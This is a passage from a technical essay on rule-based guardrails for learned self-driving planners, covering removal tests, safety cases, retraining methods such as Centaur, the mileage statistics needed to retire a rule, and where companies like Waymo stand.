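| Objection | Simulation | Closed track | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product may never fail this way | Applies, but is cheap to check | Applies, and takes longer to check | Applies, and the scene may never recur |
| The driver may react too late | No real harm | Low speeds and soft dummies limit the harm | Someone could die |
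| People have not consented | Nobody is exposed | Staff can refuse | Applies to everyone nearby |
| The change may become permanent | Harmless unless it reaches a car | Some risk that it does | Applies in full |
| A clean result may mislead | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The case for removing guardrails is strong both in simulation and on a track. In simulation, the only remaining objections are about interpreting the results, and a developer can answer most of them with more runs. On a track, the safety driver and other staff are at some risk, but they know what is switched off and can decline to take part.

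All the objections apply again on a public road, so a test there has to provide something that tests elsewhere can't. In *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2018) recommend using more realistic tests to check the assumptions behind less realistic ones, rather than just to sample more driving. By that standard, checking whether simulated cyclists swerve as real ones do is a better reason for a road test than seeing what happens.

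Often the developer can check even that assumption with the guardrail on. For example, it can learn how cyclists react to close passes from recordings of human drivers. Removing the guardrail on the road is justified only to answer a question that depends on both what the unguarded planner does and how real people respond, and few questions seem to meet that condition.

### What a safety case for the road test would contain

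Koopman (2025) defines a safety case as an argument about a specific application in a specific operating environment, and adds that it is incomplete unless it covers what happens when the system leaves that environment. A safety case for the finished car does not apply to a test with the guardrails removed, because the test changes both the car and who is responsible for preventing a crash.

In Koopman and Osyk's approach, the safety driver's effectiveness depends on whether the driver responds correctly and in time, and whether the planner's failures are of a kind and frequency that a person can supervise. A case for switching off the rule that keeps a car one metre from parked vehicles might add the following claims, which are inferred from the arguments above, not taken from a published template.

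| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only a road test can answer the question | Results from logs, simulation and the track | Existing recordings already contain the answer |
| Only one rule is off | A configuration check before each drive, and tests of every interface | Another component depended on the rule |
| The failures are predictable | Their rate and type in simulation, confirmed on the track | A new kind of failure appears |
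| The backstop catches them | Staged errors with the same drivers and equipment | A missed error, or a driver who looks away too often |
| An uncaught error does limited harm | A low speed limit, and a route chosen to avoid schools and crowds | The car leaves the route |
| The change will end | An expiry date and automatic restoration | Someone extends the test without a new review |
| Outsiders can check the plan | An independent assessor, and notice to the road authority | The assessor cannot stop the test |

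The claim about the backstop is the hardest to support. If the planner makes dangerous errors at a rate r, and the developer will accept uncaught errors at a rate h, the backstop has to catch at least

1 − h/r

of them. Suppose the planner errs dangerously once every 1,000 miles, and the developer will accept one uncaught error every 500,000 miles. The safety driver must then catch 99.8% of the errors. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to stage about 1,500 surprise errors on a track and see the driver miss none. Even that would probably overstate the driver's reliability, because people on a test track expect trouble.

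An automatic backstop makes the task more manageable. If a separate system with its own sensors catches 95% of the errors, the driver has to catch only 96% of the rest. About 60 staged errors without a miss would support the 95% figure, and about 75 would support the 96% figure. The benefit depends on the driver and the backstop failing independently. Low sun may hide a cyclist from both the driver and the backstop's camera, so the developer has to stage some errors in conditions that are bad for both.

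## When is a guardrail restored, redesigned or retired?

After a removal test identifies the planner's failures, the developer still has to decide what to do with the guardrail. The developer can restore it unchanged, make it less strict, replace it with a learned mechanism, or leave it off permanently. Restoring it is the sensible default because it would have corrected errors that the test exposed. The other options require evidence that the guardrail does harm or that something else now does its job.

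### Retraining the planner and restoring the rule

No human was driving when the simulated car mounted the kerb, so the recording of the failure contains no correct action for the planner to imitate. With DAgger, the method that corrected the kart's drift, an expert has to supply the correct action for every such scene, which takes a lot of human labour. Arasteh and colleagues use rules to identify acceptable actions instead.

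Their planner gives each candidate trajectory τ a probability P(τ). Ordinary imitation training raises the probability of the candidate nearest to the expert's path. In a failure scene, the software checks every candidate against the recorded movements of other road users. A candidate is valid if it stays on the road, hits nobody, obeys the safety and traffic rules, remains comfortable and keeps the car moving. Training then minimises

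−log Σ P(τ)

where the sum covers only the valid candidates. If their combined probability is 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if it is 90%, the loss is about 0.1. It makes no difference which valid trajectory the planner prefers, so no human has to pick the best one. Each training step also includes expert scenes, to keep the planner from forgetting what it learned from them.

In simulation, this raised the success rate from 48.7% to 72.3%. When other road users replayed their recorded paths, the share of scenarios with a collision fell from 29.1% to 15.7%, and the average distance between collisions doubled to 345 metres. The hand-written planner that supplied the expert driving still did better, with a success rate of 84.3%.

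The scenarios were deliberately difficult, but a planner that still collides in one in six of them needs its guardrail back. Arasteh and colleagues did not test the retrained planner with a guardrail. The combination might help less than expected, because the rules that mark a trajectory as valid resemble the ones a fallback layer enforces, so retraining could remove mostly errors that the guardrail would have caught anyway. The team notes that its rules check only the next three seconds, so a trajectory they mark as valid may bring the car so close to a construction site that it can't then move without risking a collision.

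The planner also became worse at copying the expert, even as its driving improved. Its imitation error jumped when the new training began and never returned to its earlier level. A developer who judged the retraining by similarity to human driving would have rejected it.

The fairest test of a retrained planner keeps the guardrail off and uses scenes outside its training data. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which also retrains a planner on its own errors, excludes planners that rely heavily on rule-based correction from its main comparison because their scores do not isolate what the network can do. The developer can restore the guardrail after testing the planner without it.

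Waymo describes a similar cycle without removing the separate layer that checks trajectories. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's driverless miles, and Waymo generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result in simulation before deployment. Waymo does not mention using the trajectories that the checking layer rejected, which would contain the masked failures.

### Narrowing a rule that is too cautious

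Sometimes the test shows that the rule was wrong. If the planner passes thousands of simulated parked cars at 80 centimetres without touching any, a one-metre rule may mostly be preventing good driving. The developer can lower the limit, apply it only in certain conditions, or make the correction gentler. Cruise made this kind of change to its pull-over manoeuvre after the San Francisco crash.

A rule is easier to narrow if it has a physical basis. In the guardrail from *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, for example, each rule comes from an established model of safety or vehicle motion and sets a single limit on throttle, brake or steering. The cornering rule uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. In that model, the sideways acceleration is

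a = v² tan δ / L

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the wheels. Suppose the developer allows 4 m/s² in a car with L = 2.8 metres. The wheels may then turn by up to 24 degrees at 5 m/s, but only by about 3 degrees at 15 m/s. A fixed limit of 3 degrees would be just as safe at the higher speed, but would prevent the car from turning at a city junction.

The rule can also become stricter or looser depending on how confident the planner is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tried this with small-scale race cars. The adjustable filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions the system was designed for, and matched the safety of the strictest one outside them. The experiments are preliminary, and the idea depends on the planner being less confident when it is wrong. A planner that confidently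 mistakes a painted wall for open road would get the loosest rule.

### Adjusting the planner while it drives

Developers could also try to make the planner correct itself. *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) argues that hand-written fallback layers take expert labour to build, do not improve with more data and tend to make the car too cautious. Its method instead updates the network's weights during the drive.

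Centaur starts from Hydra-MDP, an end-to-end planner that scores 8,192 fixed trajectories and follows the highest-scoring one. This can go wrong when one trajectory gets a high score but similar ones do not. At a roundabout, for example, Hydra-MDP picked a slight left turn into oncoming traffic, although it had given most other slight left turns low scores.

To detect such cases, Centaur samples 100 trajectories and groups them into five directions, from sharp left to sharp right. It adds up the scores in each group and divides by the total, which gives five shares p₁ to p₅. It then calculates their entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

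H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is zero when one direction has the whole score and highest when all five have equal shares. Centaur calculates a small change to the weights that would reduce H, averages that change over the last four frames, and applies it before the next decision. At the roundabout, this moved the planner's choice to the right.

The team tested Centaur on 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. The table gives the main scores out of 100.

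| | Avoids at-fault collisions | Stays on the road | Keeps time to collision | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP alone | 98.4 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| With a fallback layer | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| Centaur | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The fallback layer did slightly better than Centaur on all three safety measures, but the car hardly moved. Centaur achieved most of the safety gain and kept nearly all the progress.

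This is a poor test of fallback layers in general. Sima and colleagues' layer acts when the planner is uncertain and substitutes the nearest of 20 stock trajectories, whatever the scene, while SafetyNet's acts when a trajectory breaks a rule and builds alternatives to suit the scene. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. The team's failure-detection results imply that the layer acted in about a third of scenes. Even if the car had stood still in all of them, average progress should have fallen only to about 60, not to 10.

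Centaur also can't correct a planner that is confidently wrong. In one scene, Hydra-MDP strongly preferred a bad trajectory, and Centaur's adjustment did not change its choice. A rule against leaving the road would reject such a trajectory however confident the planner was. On 229 difficult scenes, Centaur raised the overall score from 56.5 to 74.1, but on the 11 that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians, the score fell from 71.6 to 59.3. Eleven scenes are too few to establish a weakness, but they include the situations where an error could do the most harm.

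The tests were open-loop, so they do not show whether Centaur helps a car recover from its own mistakes. A close variant of Centaur took 312 milliseconds per decision on a powerful data-centre processor, compared with 256 for the fallback layer, although Sima and colleagues expect parallel computing to reduce the time. Because the weights change during the drive, a developer also has to record those changes to reproduce a failure.

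Centaur works inside the planner, so it isn't a guardrail. A developer could use it and keep a conventional fallback layer behind it. If Centaur reduced the planner's errors, the fallback layer would have to act less often.

### The evidence needed to retire a rule

A developer who wants to retire a rule permanently needs to know how often the planner would fail without it. Suppose a car drives n miles with the rule off and has no failures. If it fails with probability p in each mile, independently, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that gives a clean run only 5% of the time:

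(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution contains the same factor of about 3 that gave the distance needed to see a rare error:

p ≈ 3/n

If a week of testing covers 1,000 miles without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 miles, or one every 333 miles, which is too high for a car on sale. A single failure during the test would raise that upper bound to about 4.7 per 1,000 miles.

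By the same formula, if the rule prevents serious injuries and the developer will accept one such failure every 100 million miles, the car has to drive 300 million miles without one. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles. Even if a certain kind of failure had never happened in those miles, it could still occur as often as once every 67 million miles. Waymo drove with its checking layer on, so those miles are evidence about the whole system, not the planner alone.

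A developer does not always have to switch a rule off to collect the miles. A fallback layer changes only the trajectories it rejects, so if it never acts during a drive, the car drives exactly as it would have without the layer, and the drive counts towards n at no added risk. When the layer does act, the developer can continue the scene in simulation with the rule off to find out whether the planner would have caused harm. This approach does not work for guardrails like Motional's optimiser, which may adjust almost every trajectory a little.

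Mileage alone cannot show that a rule is no longer needed. If the rule protects children who run out from behind buses, millions of motorway miles provide almost no evidence about it. The developer has to stage such scenes in simulation and on a track with the rule off. Each retraining also produces a new planner, which may fail in ways the old one never did. A company that drives 10 million miles a month and retrains every month can at best rule out failure rates above 3 per 10 million miles for any one version, unless it can show that the versions behave alike.

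The developer also has to check that nothing else depended on the rule, and revise the safety case if it relied on the rule. It makes sense to leave the retired rule in log-only mode, so that the developer notices if a later planner starts to break it.

These demands are heavy enough that a rule which almost never acts is usually worth keeping, since it does little harm. Developers most want to retire rules that act often and needlessly. But removing one of these changes the car's behaviour the most, and few of the miles driven with it on count as evidence of how the car will drive without it, so narrowing the rule is usually easier to justify than retiring it.

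### Do rules make a good planner worse?

The case for retiring rules is stronger if they restrict a planner that drives better than a rule-based one. In 2023 the evidence strongly favored rules. On the standard nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, Dauner and colleagues' hand-written planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92, while the best learned planner they tested scored 72. Even the car-following formula they had started from, which was more than twenty years old, scored 77. Adding a learned component to PDM-Closed did not change its score.

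Learned planners have since closed much of the gap. Dauner and colleagues, *G2DP* (2026) and Look list the results below for the same scenes with reactive traffic.

| Planner | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 |
| Flow Planner | Learned | 83 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 83 |
| CaRL | Learned, by reinforcement | 91 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | Learned, then adjusted by rules | 93 |

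Rules still raised Diffusion Planner's score by ten points. Le Large and colleagues also observed that scores rose substantially across many planners whenever a team added a rule-based component.

This benchmark favours rule-based planners, though. PDM-Closed chooses trajectories with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, and the simulated traffic follows the same car-following formula PDM-Closed uses to generate proposals. With the more lifelike traffic in *nuPlan-R*, PDM-Closed kept a small lead over Diffusion Planner on randomly chosen scenes, at 90.6 to 88.5, but fell behind on difficult ones. It met a basic standard on every core measure in only 47% of the difficult scenes, compared with 65% for Diffusion Planner.

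Rules seem to do worst where drivers have to negotiate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) compared PDM-Closed with a planner that learned by driving against copies of itself, using 1,000 scenes with merges, blocked lanes and dense traffic and another 1,000 selected at random. In the figures below, the surrounding traffic follows the car-following formula.

| Planner | Interactive scenes | Random scenes |
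|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written) | 24.0 | 63.7 |
| Self-taught planner | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| Both combined | 48.5 | 65.8 |

A car scores zero if it causes a collision or fails to reach its goal, and PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its low score does not mean that it crashed in three-quarters of the interactive scenes. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that tests of rare situations partly measure such limits in PDM-Closed's design, and reports that its own newer rule-based planner clearly outperforms PDM-Closed. The self-taught planner had a different weakness. It collided substantially more often with every other kind of traffic than with traffic that behaved like its training partners.

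Distelzweig and colleagues' combined planner reverses the usual arrangement by letting PDM-Closed drive most of the time. The learned planner takes over only when every hand-written proposal would crash, leave the road or make no progress. Even then, the software simulates the learned planner's preferred actions for one second and scores them before choosing.

Two results for UniAD appear to conflict. Sima and colleagues report that its final, hand-written collision-avoidance step lowered its NAVSIM score from 83.4 to 75.2. They attribute the drop to lost progress, but the collision and road-keeping scores also fell, so the step did not make the car safer. By contrast, Look improved UniAD's driving by replacing its learned planner with textbook ones. Nine of the 16 he tried scored higher than UniAD's own planner in HUGSIM, and the best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's.

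The two results are compatible if UniAD's particular correction step is a bad one. Look measured UniAD with the step on, so part of the textbook planners' lead may come from not using it. Simple caution does not seem to explain the lead, because the lead was largest where the best textbook planner and UniAD drove at similar speeds. But UniAD is only one system, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. Look recommends combining learned and rule-based planning.

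Most of these studies compare whole planners, so they provide only indirect evidence about guardrails. Rules that can't negotiate a merge may still be good at detecting that a trajectory leads into a wall. The results are stronger evidence against guardrails that take over the driving for long periods than against those that reject an occasional trajectory and immediately return control.

### Where the companies stand

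Waymo is the most explicit defender of guardrails. In August 2026, it called an independent onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for driving without a human at large scale. The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo says it tried such systems, but it has not published a comparison that outsiders could check.

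Waymo insists on a separate check of its network's planned trajectory, but it does not defend hand-written driving in general. It has replaced many specialised modules with a few large networks because it prefers data to "brittle human priors", and it describes the validation layer itself as AI-based. Its network outputs objects and road layouts as well as a trajectory, so that the validation layer has something to check the trajectory against. Sima and colleagues object to requiring these extra outputs because people have to label objects and roads in the training data, whereas recordings of human driving need no labels. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an independent check justifies the labelling.

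Axios describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, but its article is based on an interview with a rival. The description also does not show which explicit rules the three companies keep, because an end-to-end network can have guardrails on its output. Sima and colleagues cite a 2024 video by Wayve as an example of end-to-end planning with a fallback layer. If they describe it correctly, Wayve is closer to Waymo's position than Axios's description suggests.

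Four of the eight researchers who developed Centaur as an alternative to fallback layers list NVIDIA as an affiliation, but NVIDIA says it keeps a conventional safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Comma.ai has gone furthest in publicly documenting the removal of hand-written rules, though many of those rules were driving aids, not guardrails. Because its customers watch the road, Comma.ai can retire a rule on much weaker evidence than a company whose cars have no human driver.
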